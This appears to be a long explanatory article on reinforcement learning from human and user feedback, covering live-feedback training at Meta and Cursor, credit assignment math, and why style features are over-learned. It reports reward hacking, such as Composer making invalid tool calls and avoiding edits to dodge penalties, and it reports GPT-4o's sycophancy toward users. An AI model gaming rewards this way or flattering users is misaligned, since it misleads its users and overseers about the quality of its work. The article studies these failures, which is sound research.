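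Fresh comparisons during training add information. Ziegler and colleagues collected labels throughout a run and retrained the reward model 19 times. Labelers preferred the resulting policy's summaries of Reddit posts 71% of the time over those from a policy trained only on ratings of the original model's output. Meta gathered new comparisons every week for Llama 2 because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly once the policy produces unfamiliar answers.

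### What live users add

Live feedback is plentiful, but each signal may carry very little information. Only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages receive a Love reaction. Han and colleagues trained two models with different weights on predicted Love reactions and tested them against a baseline, using at least a million prompts for each version. The Love reaction rate rose by 9.7% with the lower weight and by 28% with the higher one. With reactions this rare, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly 9% between two groups of a million, so the 9.7% gain is only just detectable.

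Over-optimized models exploited even this sparse signal. Users often add a heart to end a conversation warmly, and the models produced repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Predicted helpfulness also fell as the weight on Love reactions rose.

Some signals from live users are too noisy to serve as the main reward. Nie and colleagues could draw on millions of interactions with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They tried predicting emoji reactions, written feedback and whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. They found these signals noisy even after extensive filtering, so the preferences of trained annotators remained the primary reward.

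Cursor Tab's users give much denser feedback, because they accept or reject each suggestion. Detecting a one-percentage-point difference between the acceptance rates of two kinds of suggestion, when both are near 50%, takes about 19,200 judgements of each kind, or 38,400 in total. Tab receives that many requests in about eight seconds. Even if only one request in a hundred led to a suggestion that a user judged, Tab would collect enough judgements in under 15 minutes.

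Cursor trains Tab directly on these responses. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion gets 0.75, a rejected one gets −0.25, and showing nothing gets zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 25%. Cursor deploys a new version and collects the data for the next training step within two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Together, these figures suggest that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and that users would have rejected most of the suggestions the model stopped making.

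### Retraining Composer every five hours

Cursor has applied the same approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor deploys a version of the model, collects billions of tokens of interactions with it, and turns users' responses into rewards. Daily Dose of DS, an online data-science publication, dates the announcement to March 2026 and gives two examples of what Cursor rewards or penalizes: whether the user kept a suggested edit, and whether they sent a dissatisfied follow-up. After updating the model's weights, Cursor runs automated tests to check for regressions. If the results are good, it releases the new version. It sometimes releases several versions in a day.

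Because the cycle is short, training uses data from the current model or one very close to it. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data, the signal is noisy, so training needs large batches. There are also far fewer judgements than tokens. At 10,000 tokens per interaction, a billion tokens would come from 100,000 interactions.

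Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving different users different versions. The model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response delays fell by 10.3%. Cursor published no sample sizes or error margins. If the reward also included kept edits and dissatisfied messages, the gains on those two measures show that training improved what it rewarded, but they are weaker evidence that the code got better.

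Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work, one of which was to make invalid tool calls. It calls tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor originally discarded training examples in which a call was invalid. Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. This behavior doesn't require a plan, although Jackson and colleagues describe the calls as deliberate. Training lowered the probability of failed attempts but never that of invalid calls, and because probabilities must add up to one, invalid calls could become more common on hard tasks. Cursor fixed the problem by treating invalid calls as negative examples.

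In the second exploit, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it lost no reward for code it didn't write. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward function meant that the incentive to ask never reversed, and without intervention the model would have made far fewer edits. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward. Tab's reward is deliberately similar, because showing nothing is meant to earn more than showing a suggestion that users will probably reject.

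Both exploits took advantage of the software that converted responses into rewards, and neither depended on users misjudging the work. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on a live product creates more openings for such exploits, since every step from data collection to reward calculation can contain a flaw. But they argue that live training also makes cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulated environment gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will complain if it doesn't work, which alerts developers to each exploit.

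This is a good argument for failures that users can see, such as an unfinished programming task. It is much weaker for flaws that users don't notice or that they enjoy, such as the affectionate farewells that earned hearts at Meta. Jackson and colleagues say that a higher reward means a better model *if* the reward truly captures what users want, but in a blind spot it doesn't. Developers can also catch exploits in simulated training. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a later model found leftover files and compiled code that let it reconstruct material it was supposed to work out for itself, and the company's monitoring tools helped to catch it.

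### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

Users exposed the problem with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but only after many of their earlier judgements had been misleading. The update added a new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed memory and used fresher data, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI still considers the clicks useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

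Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. A user may click thumbs-up on a supportive reply long before finding out whether the advice was good.

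OpenAI's checks before launch mostly missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

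A larger A/B test might not have helped. OpenAI's tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they partly measure the same approval that the new reward signal encouraged. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in a thousand had clicked once, OpenAI would have had 500,000 judgements and a margin of error of about 0.14 percentage points. Those clicks would have measured very precisely how much users liked the model, but not whether it was telling them the truth. Although there were few expert testers, they were judging something other than user approval.

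The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm. It then rolled back the release, which took about a day.

It is still uncertain how much the clicks contributed, because OpenAI didn't say how many ratings it used or report an experiment that removed the feedback signal while keeping the other changes. It also said that users' stored memories could make sycophancy worse in some cases. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block launches over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good.

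## How does training decide which words earned the reward?

A reward model gives one score to a whole answer, but a language model generates the answer one token at a time, so training has to use that one score to adjust the probabilities of hundreds of tokens. Working out which parts of the answer raised or lowered the score is called credit assignment. Standard training computes exactly how the model's parameters affect the probability of each token, but it estimates how each token affected the score by averaging over many answers.

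### From one score to hundreds of updates

Let θ stand for the weights of the network. Leaving the KL penalty aside, training tries to raise the expected reward, which is the sum over all possible answers of their probability times their score. Only the probabilities depend on θ, so the gradient (the direction in which to change the weights) is the sum of r(x, y) ∇π(y | x). Because ∇π equals π ∇ log π, this sum is an average over the policy's own answers:

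$$\nabla_\theta J \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x) \,\right]$$

Training can estimate this average from a few sampled answers, without listing every possible one. The score only has to be a number, so it can come from a reward model, a user's click or a program.

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. This gives the token-level policy gradient:

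$$\nabla_\theta J \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, \sum_{t=1}^{T} (r - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\right]$$

Here y_t is the token at position t, y_{<t} is the text before it, and b is a baseline, such as the average score for the prompt. Subtracting b doesn't change the expected gradient, because probabilities add up to one, but it makes individual estimates less noisy. The difference r − b is called the advantage. Training makes the sampled tokens more likely when the advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative.

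The network gives every possible token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts these scores into probabilities. Suppose an answer opens with the word "Great", which had a probability of 0.3, and the answer's advantage is 0.6. The update raises the logit of "Great" in proportion to 0.6 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.42. It lowers the logits of all other tokens by the same total, divided among them in proportion to their probabilities.

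Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in neural networks, then computes how a tiny change in each weight would affect the log-probability of each token. If flattery raised the score, training can strengthen it without anyone noticing the flattery or finding the weights that produce it.

The factor r − b is the same for every token in the answer, so "Great", the name of the drug and the final full stop all get a weight of 0.6. The update specifies exactly how to make this answer more likely, but doesn't show which token made it score well.

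### A flattering opener and a correct fact

Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for a correct fact and 0.2 for a flattering opener. The policy includes each one half the time, independently. If training samples each combination once, the average score is 0.6, and the advantages are as follows:

| Answer | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Opener, right | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Opener, wrong | 0.2 | −0.4 |
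| No opener, right | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| No opener, wrong | 0.0 | −0.6 |

The opener occurs in the first two answers, so its total credit is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The correct fact occurs in the first and third, so its total is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0. These totals equal the amounts that the reward model gives for each. Comparing the answers has separated the credit for the opener from the credit for the fact, although every token in an answer received the same advantage.

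Now suppose training samples only two answers, "opener, right" and "no opener, wrong". The average is still 0.6, and the advantages are 0.6 and −0.6. The opener and the fact each get a credit of 0.6, because they appear together in the first answer and are both missing from the second, so training can't separate their effects.

Another pair of samples can be wrong in the opposite direction. With "no opener, right" and "opener, wrong", the advantages are 0.4 and −0.4, so the fact gains 0.4 and the opener loses 0.4. On average across the two cases, the fact gains 0.5 and the opener gains 0.1, which is the correct ratio of five to one.

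This cancellation is a general property of the policy gradient. The policy draws each token at random given the text before it, so every answer works like a randomized experiment. A token's expected credit depends on how much higher the average final score is after that token than after the alternatives at the same point. If the model adds a cheerful sign-off mainly after correct facts, the sign-off will appear in many high-scoring answers. But its expected credit is zero, because once the fact is written, the score is the same with or without the sign-off. Human comparisons lack this protection because nobody randomizes which features occur together in the answers that raters see.

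It takes many samples to distinguish a small effect from noise. If training draws random pairs from the four equally likely answers, the opener's credit averages 0.05 per pair, with a standard deviation of about 0.25. Its total credit takes roughly 100 pairs to reach twice the standard deviation of the noise, while the fact's credit does so in about four. Over 100 pairs, a worthless opener would typically gain or lose about 2.5 by chance, which is half the rewarded opener's expected gain. These chance gains tend to cancel over time, but until they do, training may make a useless phrase more common.

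The same problem occurs in real training with several rewards. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026) describes a model that writes database queries and earns separate rewards for correct format, a query that runs, and a query that returns the right result. In one training answer, only the selected column was wrong. The baseline method, a variant of GRPO, standardizes each reward separately and then adds them up. The credit for format and for running outweighed the penalty for the wrong result, so training reinforced the whole query, including the wrong column.

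One remedy assigns each reward mainly to the tokens it concerns. The model processes its answer again with and without one checker's information, such as the error message from the database. The more that information changes the model's predictions at a token, the larger the token's share of that checker's reward or penalty. Average accuracy on database queries rose from 71.6% to 73.2% with a 7-billion-parameter model, and on instruction following from 61.4% to 62.5% with a 4-billion-parameter one. These modest gains suggest that averaging already separates most of the credit in these tasks.

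### How GRPO and PPO share out the credit

GRPO works much like the four-answer example, but also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In the example the standard deviation is 0.51, so the advantages become 1.18, −0.78, 0.78 and −1.18, and the fact still gets five times as much credit as the opener. The division matters more when successes are rare. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage.

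PPO tries to distinguish between tokens by training a second network, the value network or critic, to estimate the expected final reward from the text so far. Suppose an answer earns a reward of 1, and the estimate was steady at 0.5 before a key token and at 0.9 after it. In the simplest setting, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the estimate just before that token, so the tokens up to and including the key one get 0.5 and those after it get 0.1. The opposite extreme uses only the change in the estimate from one token to the next, so the key token gets 0.4, the last token gets the remaining 0.1, and the others get nothing.

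This works only as well as the value network does. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) tested value networks on mathematics problems and measured the true value of a half-finished solution by having the model complete it many times. Most steps hardly changed the chance of success. When several next steps were possible, the value network's ranking of them was barely better than random.

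Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, found a similar failure. When the model wrongly concluded in one solution that an equation had only one answer, the measured chance of success fell by 99 percentage points, but the value network predicted a rise of about 4 points. Across many solutions, the network got the direction of change right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end. Their redesigned value network builds each estimate by adding a learned increment to the previous one. With the policy held fixed, it got the direction right 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a standard network trained with the same loss. PPO with the new design scored 7.0 points higher on mathematics with one base model and 8.4 points higher with another. The two-point improvement in predicting direction may not explain gains that large.

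Both papers tested problems with a right or wrong final answer. A reward for tone might be easier for a value network to predict, because tone is often apparent from the first sentence, but neither paper tested this. On reasoning tasks, at least, PPO's credit assignment seems to be noisier than GRPO's and hardly more precise.

Developers can replace the value network with more sampling. Kazemnejad and colleagues return to intermediate points in a solution, sample several continuations from each, and use their average score as the value. This beat PPO and GRPO on two sets of mathematics problems in as little as a third of the computing time, although each training step took longer. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), from Meta, the model tries to find the faulty step in a wrong solution and then samples new continuations from there. This worked better than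 both GRPO and restarting at random points. Both methods use only the scorer's output, so they also work with automatic checks.

Long tasks make the problem harder because one score covers more tokens. *T1* (2026) trains an agent that works in a computer terminal and earns partial credit for each test it passes. The score is still a single number placed on the last token of each chunk of work, and only the value function spreads it over the earlier tokens.

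### Giving each token its own reward

A reward model outputs a single number, but some of the computation behind that number concerns particular tokens. Researchers have tried to extract this information and turn it into rewards for individual tokens.

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides the reward among tokens using the reward model's attention weights, which control how strongly the model draws on each token when it computes the score. A token with 5% of the attention in the last layer receives 5% of the reward. In a small experiment on writing positive film reviews, this method reached ordinary PPO's best score in fewer than half as many steps. In a dialogue task, it raised the average reward during training from 5.78 to 6.55. But spreading the reward evenly over all tokens reached 6.44, so most of the gain came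 from giving rewards throughout the answer rather than from knowing which tokens mattered.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, instead ran the reward model on every partial answer. A token's reward is the score of the text up to and including that token, minus the score of the text before it:

$$\tilde r_t \;=\; r(x, y_{\le t}) - r(x, y_{<t})$$

RED rewards each token by how much it changes the score of the answer so far. If someone asks whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse and the answer starts with "Yes", that word may account for most of the final score. The rewards add up to the score of the whole answer minus the score of the prompt alone, because the intermediate scores cancel. On a question-answering dataset, RED raised a LLaMA model's average reward from 1.46 with PPO to 3.48, while attention-based credit lowered it to −0.43. This suggests that attention isn't a reliable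 guide to which tokens affect the score.

RED relies on a reward model's scores for fragments of answers, which may be unreliable because the model learns from comparisons of complete answers. This may not matter much, because RED still beat ordinary PPO after Li and colleagues added random noise to the token rewards while keeping the total unchanged.

Two methods from 2026 use the reward model's gradients, which show how a small change to each token's internal representation would alter the score. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe the simpler one, training-free attribution, in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*. It estimates how much the score would change if a meaningless padding token replaced a given token. Testing every token separately would mean running the reward model hundreds of times per answer, so the method uses the gradient to estimate all the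 changes at once.

One method starts from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, and gives extra reward or penalty to the most influential tokens in each step. With a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, GRPO alone reached an average of 48.0% on seven benchmarks. Adding the step scores raised this to 50.6%, and dividing them among tokens raised it to 53.8%. The result depended heavily on the quality of the process reward model. With two others, the averages were 52.4% and 50.0%.

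Direction-aware credit also takes the policy's alternatives into account. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, estimate whether making the sampled token more likely would raise the score. Let p(b) be the policy's probability for token b at some position, and a the token it sampled. C(b) is the estimated gain in score from putting b there, compared with the policy's average choice. The token's credit is

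$$d \;=\; \frac{1}{\sigma}\left[\, p(a)\,C(a) \;-\; \sum_b p(b)^2\, C(b) \,\right]$$

where σ is the scale that GRPO uses to standardize rewards. Suppose only two tokens are possible, the better one would score 2 points more, and σ is 1. If both have a probability of 0.5, then C is 1 and −1, and choosing the better token earns a credit of 0.5. If the policy already picks the better one 90% of the time, its credit falls to 0.036. Large credits therefore go to tokens where the reward model has a clear preference and the policy is undecided.

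The method then multiplies each token's GRPO advantage by a weight between 0.25 and 4, keeping the average weight at 1. In one training example, a high-scoring answer about the "Greek Empire" included the phrase "or more accurately, Ancient Greece", and the word "accurately" got an especially large weight. In a poor answer that guessed a search engine from too few clues, most of the extra suppression fell on "Google".

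Hu and colleagues trained four models this way, and all four did better than with GRPO on every measure. They measured answer quality partly with AlpacaEval, a benchmark where a language model compares answers. The largest gain in answer quality was for a 14-billion-parameter base model, whose AlpacaEval win rate rose from 37% to 50%. For the instruction-trained version, it rose only from 72.8% to 73.7%, less than the variation between training runs. The placement of the weights mattered. When the researchers shuffled them among the tokens of each answer, the base model's win rate dropped to 33%, below plain GRPO.

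Seven people also compared answers to 120 prompts from versions of the base model trained with each of four methods. Direction-aware credit won on 78 prompts, GRPO on 20, training-free attribution on 18 and RED on 4. Training-free attribution and RED did no better than GRPO's uniform credit in this setting, despite their gains elsewhere.

None of these methods fully separates good tokens from bad ones. Attention-based credit and direction-aware credit give every token the same sign as the whole answer, so a harmful phrase in a good answer still gets some reinforcement. Training-free attribution does the same within each step, and because it uses only the size of a token's influence, not its direction, it can give extra reward to a token that lowered the score of a good step. When Wu and colleagues took direction into account, average accuracy fell to 52.6%. RED can give tokens in the same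 answer rewards of opposite signs.

Token rewards can also credit words by accident. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, studied a method without a reward model. After the model writes an answer, the method adds feedback, such as a correct solution, to the model's input and rewards each token in the answer that the feedback makes more probable. On a programming problem, the filler phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" received as much reward as the choice of algorithm.

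The correction measures how probable each token would be if the same answer and feedback were attached to an unrelated problem, and subtracts a small part of that from the token's reward. Filler stays probable whatever the problem, so it loses most of its credit. Across four science subjects and a tool-use test, average accuracy rose from 66.0% to 67.0% with one model and from 63.8% to 68.2% with another. Subtracting too much made the results worse.

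### Accidental credit and undeserved credit

Finer credit assignment can reduce accidental credit, which goes to tokens that appeared in a good answer but contributed nothing to its score. It can also direct undeserved credit more precisely to the tokens that raised the score only because the evaluator has a blind spot. Perfect credit assignment would eliminate accidental credit but still pass on all the undeserved credit.

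The flattering opener shows how large the second effect could be. If each token received exactly its own reward, the opener would gain 0.1 in every pair of answers where only one has it, regardless of which answer has the correct fact. Its total credit would then stand out from the noise after about four pairs instead of about 100. The correct fact would hardly benefit, because its effect was already easy to detect. Precise credit helps small effects most, and many of an evaluator's blind spots may be small.

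Dividing the reward among individual words shouldn't change where training would eventually end up, at least for the two older methods. Chan and colleagues keep each answer's total reward the same, and RED subtracts only an amount that depends on the prompt. The same answers to each prompt therefore still score highest, including those with a flattering opener. But developers stop training well before the optimum, so a method that approaches it faster can produce a more heavily optimized model in the same number of steps.

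Chan and colleagues warned that better optimization could make a model overfit the reward model, particularly if the reward model is easy to exploit. In their experiments, their method showed no more over-optimization than ordinary RLHF, but they say they did not explore the question fully. Their method also reached a higher reward at the same KL divergence from the reference model, so limiting the divergence would not necessarily limit how far training exploits a flaw.

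RED gives more informative evidence because Li and colleagues had both the reward model and GPT-4 compare the trained models with the model before reinforcement learning. The table shows how often the reward model preferred each trained model, and each trained model's wins minus its losses when GPT-4 was the judge.

| Task and base model | Reward model's win rate, PPO → RED | GPT-4's margin, PPO → RED |
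|---|---|---|
| Questions, LLaMA | 91% → 98% | 2 → 39 points |
| Questions, LLaMA3 | 69% → 84% | 12.5 → 13 points |
| Questions, Qwen2.5 | 70% → 76% | 6.5 → 5 points |
| Summaries, LLaMA | 77% → 81% | 15 → 33 points |
| Summaries, LLaMA3 | 86% → 88% | 59.5 → 57 points |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 | 81% → 91% | 31 → 44 points |

The reward model preferred RED's answers more often in all six cases. By GPT-4's judgments, the answers clearly improved in three cases and barely changed in the other three. For LLaMA3 on questions, the win rate rose 15 points under the reward model but only half a point under GPT-4. This is what we would expect if finer credit sometimes taught the model to score higher with the reward model without improving the answers. It isn't proof, since GPT-4 has biases of its own. The GPT-4 percentages also move in half-point steps, which suggests about 200 comparisons each, so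 differences of a few points mean little.

In the human evaluation by Hu and colleagues, however, people strongly preferred the answers from the model trained with direction-aware credit, so for that model the higher reward did reflect better answers. But the evaluators judged only one model, and it started from a base model with little training in following instructions, so it probably had a lot of room for real improvement. The evaluators might also share some of the blind spots of the people whose ratings trained the reward model.

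None of these experiments planted a known flaw in a reward model and compared how quickly training exploited it under uniform and token-level credit, and none reported sycophancy separately. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports the closest comparison, though it made rewards more detailed in a different way. It compared programming models rewarded only for passing all tests with models that earned partial credit for each test passed. Each answer still got a single score. With partial credit, the rapid rise in reward hacking came slightly later, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and by the end of training both groups hacked about equally often. The first 50 hacks did receive a smaller average advantage under partial credit, probably because honest attempts also earned some reward, which raised the baseline.

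## Why are superficial rater-pleasing features learned so readily?

In the four-answer example, a correct fact earned five times as much as a flattering opener. The opener's advantage is that it can be used to answer almost any question, whereas any particular fact matters for very few. Length, lists, bold type and a confident tone share this advantage. These features also already vary between a model's samples, take few decisions to produce, and require no knowledge of the subject.

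### Counting the prompts

Suppose a feature is possible on a share f of prompts, appears in a share q of the answers to those prompts, and adds w to the score. Suppose also that a single logit in the network controls how often it appears on all of them. The feature adds f × q × w to the average reward per prompt, and the slope of that quantity with respect to the logit is

$$\text{push} \;=\; f \times q(1-q) \times w$$

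The factor q(1 − q), familiar from the formula for agreement, peaks at 0.25 when half the answers have the feature.

If an opener adds 0.2 to the reward and appears in half the answers to every prompt, training pushes the model toward it by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05 per prompt. For a fact that adds 1 to the reward but matters on only one prompt in 1,000, and that the model gets right half the time, the push is 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.00025, which is 200 times weaker. If the model gets the fact right in only 1% of answers, the push is about 5,000 times weaker than the opener's. If it never produces the fact, training has nothing to reinforce. A model can praise a question about tax law without knowing the subject, so training can reinforce the praise even when the model can't produce the facts.

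The fact did need fewer relevant pairs of answers for its credit to stand out, about four compared with 100 for the opener. But if the fact matters on one prompt in 1,000, it takes about 4,000 prompts to get four relevant ones, so the opener still stands out 40 times sooner. In a run of 31,000 prompts, roughly the number used for InstructGPT, the opener can earn credit on all of them and the fact on about 31.

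The substance of an answer often depends on many tokens being right together. A 20-step calculation with a 95% chance of success at each step comes out right 36% of the time, and training has to raise every step to about 99.5% to bring that up to 90%. Training can make 90% of answers open with praise by changing the probabilities of only a token or two at the start.

These advantages affect only how fast features are learned, because the optimal policy for one prompt doesn't depend on how many other prompts share a feature. At β = 0.1, a gain of 0.2 raises the opener's share of answers from 50% to 88%, while a gain of 1 multiplies the odds of the fact by about 22,000. With unlimited training, the fact would become nearly certain on its own prompts. Developers stop much earlier, when the model has learned the common features but not most of the rare ones.

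### Accuracy has common habits too

Comparing praise with a single fact understates the push toward accuracy, because there are so many facts. If every prompt depended on one fact worth 1, the facts together would get a push of 0.25 per prompt, five times the opener's. But this push is split among many separate facts, and learning one may do little to help the model learn the others.

Habits of accuracy, such as checking the user's premise, rechecking a calculation, or admitting uncertainty, can improve answers on many subjects. A habit that adds 1 point on a fifth of prompts gets a push of 0.2 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.05, the same as the opener. If it helps on half of all prompts, it gets 0.125. Training can reinforce such habits as readily as flattery if evaluators notice the difference. However, a rater sees a bulleted list at a glance, while checking a premise takes work. If raters catch only a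 fifth of false premises, the habit's average gain drops from 1 to 0.2 and its push from 0.05 to 0.01.

### How much of the early gain was length

Some of the first evidence on what models learned from this training concerns the length of their responses. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO, using feedback from three datasets. WebGPT contains 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to open questions. Stack contains 100,000 pairs of technical answers ranked by StackExchange users' upvotes. RLCD contains 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies, in which a model wrote one reply under instructions meant to improve it and the other under instructions meant to make it worse.

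To separate the effect of length from that of other features, the researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. Any gain within a bin couldn't come from a shift to longer answers. They also trained models using only a score that peaked at a chosen target length, instead of a learned reward.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
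| Comparisons won by the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, a fairly mild bias towards longer answers accounted for nearly all of the improvement in reward. Length didn't explain the other 2%, but that figure is shaky because few answers from before and after training were of similar length. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the unexplained share was 15%. The share was also higher on Stack, perhaps partly because the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

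The win rates in the last two rows come from language models imitating human annotators, and these judges may favour longer answers. Singhal and colleagues checked this by drawing eight answers from the starting model and keeping the longest. On WebGPT, these answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while answers from the model trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. So the judges were responding to something besides length. Without the KL penalty, the length-only model's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. The researchers suggest that the penalty discourages padding and repetition, so the model has to become more descriptive to write more. If so, rewarding a purely superficial feature led to some real improvement in the answers.

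Models could also learn from substance when length offered no shortcut. After the researchers balanced the Stack comparisons by length, the resulting model wrote shorter answers than the starting model, and the judges preferred them to the standard PPO model's answers 57% of the time. The same change didn't help on the other two datasets. The models were all small and trained on public data from 2023 or earlier, so the shares in the table are weak evidence about today's leading systems.

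### Formatting, and several biases at once

Raters' preferences may depend mostly on fairly few features. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* reports that in six widely used feedback datasets, just 5 to 10 plain-language concepts, such as having several paragraphs and headers, account for much of the preference signal. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found that both people and GPT-4 favoured longer answers, bold type, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, and that GPT-4 usually favoured them more strongly.

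Zhang and colleagues then added a formatting bias to training data and measured its effects. They took about 72,000 comparisons, removed those containing bold type or lists, and added pairs of answers that differed only in formatting, with the formatted one marked as better. About 500 such pairs, or 0.7% of the data, were enough to raise a reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. Llama models with 8 billion parameters used more bold type and lists after being trained against biased reward models.

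The training method affected how biased the model became toward formatting. One version of DPO used a fixed set of answers to 60,000 prompts, while another kept sampling new answers from the current model. After 20,000 prompts, the sampling version was about as biased as the fixed version was at the end of training, and it later became more biased. PPO, which also samples new answers, ended up more biased than the fixed version too. Zhang and colleagues argue that formatting is easier for a model to change than quality. Their experiments are consistent with that, but they didn't introduce an equally strong preference for better content and compare the two.

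*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) planted two biases at once, using a feature that had every advantage described in the frequency argument. Each answer ended with a signature whose first name suggested both a gender and a race, and 60 simulated annotators on the whole favoured female-coded and black-coded names. A third of the annotators leaned against black-coded names, which won only 67% of the comparisons where nothing but the name differed. The starting model used each group of names about half the time. After DPO, a model with half a billion parameters used female-coded names 96% of the time and black-coded names 99% of the time. An 8-billion-parameter model changed by similar amounts.

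The frequency argument doesn't explain another result from the same researchers. In MultiPref, a dataset with 227 human annotators, people favoured longer answers and answers with Markdown formatting almost equally, each winning about 73% of the time. DPO lengthened the smaller model's answers by 96 tokens, from an average of 289, but the share with Markdown rose only from 58% to 62%, which is within the margin of error. The frequency argument would lead us to expect a large increase, because formatting is possible on nearly every prompt and, at 58%, its presence varied almost as much as a yes-or-no feature can.

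Part of the explanation may be that Ferrara and colleagues adjusted the Markdown rate for length, which removes any formatting that came with longer answers. The preference for formatting reached the model's implicit reward but hardly changed what the model wrote. Evidently, a feature's popularity with raters and frequency across prompts are not enough to predict whether training will amplify it.

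In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) looked for the same imbalance inside two Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which researchers can label. Without changing the models themselves, they trained a small add-on to turn these features up or down so that the model fitted a set of preference data. Then they cancelled the add-on's changes to one group of features at a time.

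In the 2-billion-parameter model, cancelling the changes to style features, such as punctuation and list formatting, raised the training loss from 2.58 to 5.12. Cancelling the changes to features for honesty, ethics and safety raised it only to 2.63. Per feature, style mattered about 37 times as much in this model and nearly 6 times as much in a 9-billion-parameter model. The comparison leaves out features for factual knowledge and reasoning, so it doesn't directly compare style with correctness. The add-on is also an imperfect substitute for ordinary training, since it reduced the larger model's score on a mathematics test from 76% to zero, while a conventionally tuned version scored 78%.

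### Which tokens change

Comparing a model's token choices before and after tuning is another way to see what it learned. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had the tuned chat version of Llama 2 answer 1,000 instructions, always picking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the untuned base model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the chat model's token. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time.

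The tokens outside the top three were often stylistic, such as "Thank" and "Great" in polite openers, "Here" before a list, "However" and "sorry" in caveats and refusals, and "Remember" before closing advice. The differences were largest near the start of an answer. In one answer about a dog breed, the base model's top-ranked tokens included the word "Chihuahua" and the animal's weight. Lin and colleagues also found that untuned base models, given standing instructions and three example answers in the right style, matched or beat some tuned ones.

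This seemed to show that tuning mostly teaches style, but the method has two weaknesses as evidence about RLHF. Of the three tuned models that the researchers compared with their base models, only Llama 2 chat had gone through RLHF, and it had also learned from written examples, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. The method also counts a token as unchanged if the base model would have picked it at that point, even when an earlier, changed token had set the direction of the answer.

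*Nudging* (2024), a later study of the same kind, found that base and tuned models disagree more often where the base model is uncertain, which is also where the factor q(1 − q) tends to be large. For example, a base model may put almost all its probability on one word when completing a fact, but spread it over many words when beginning an answer.

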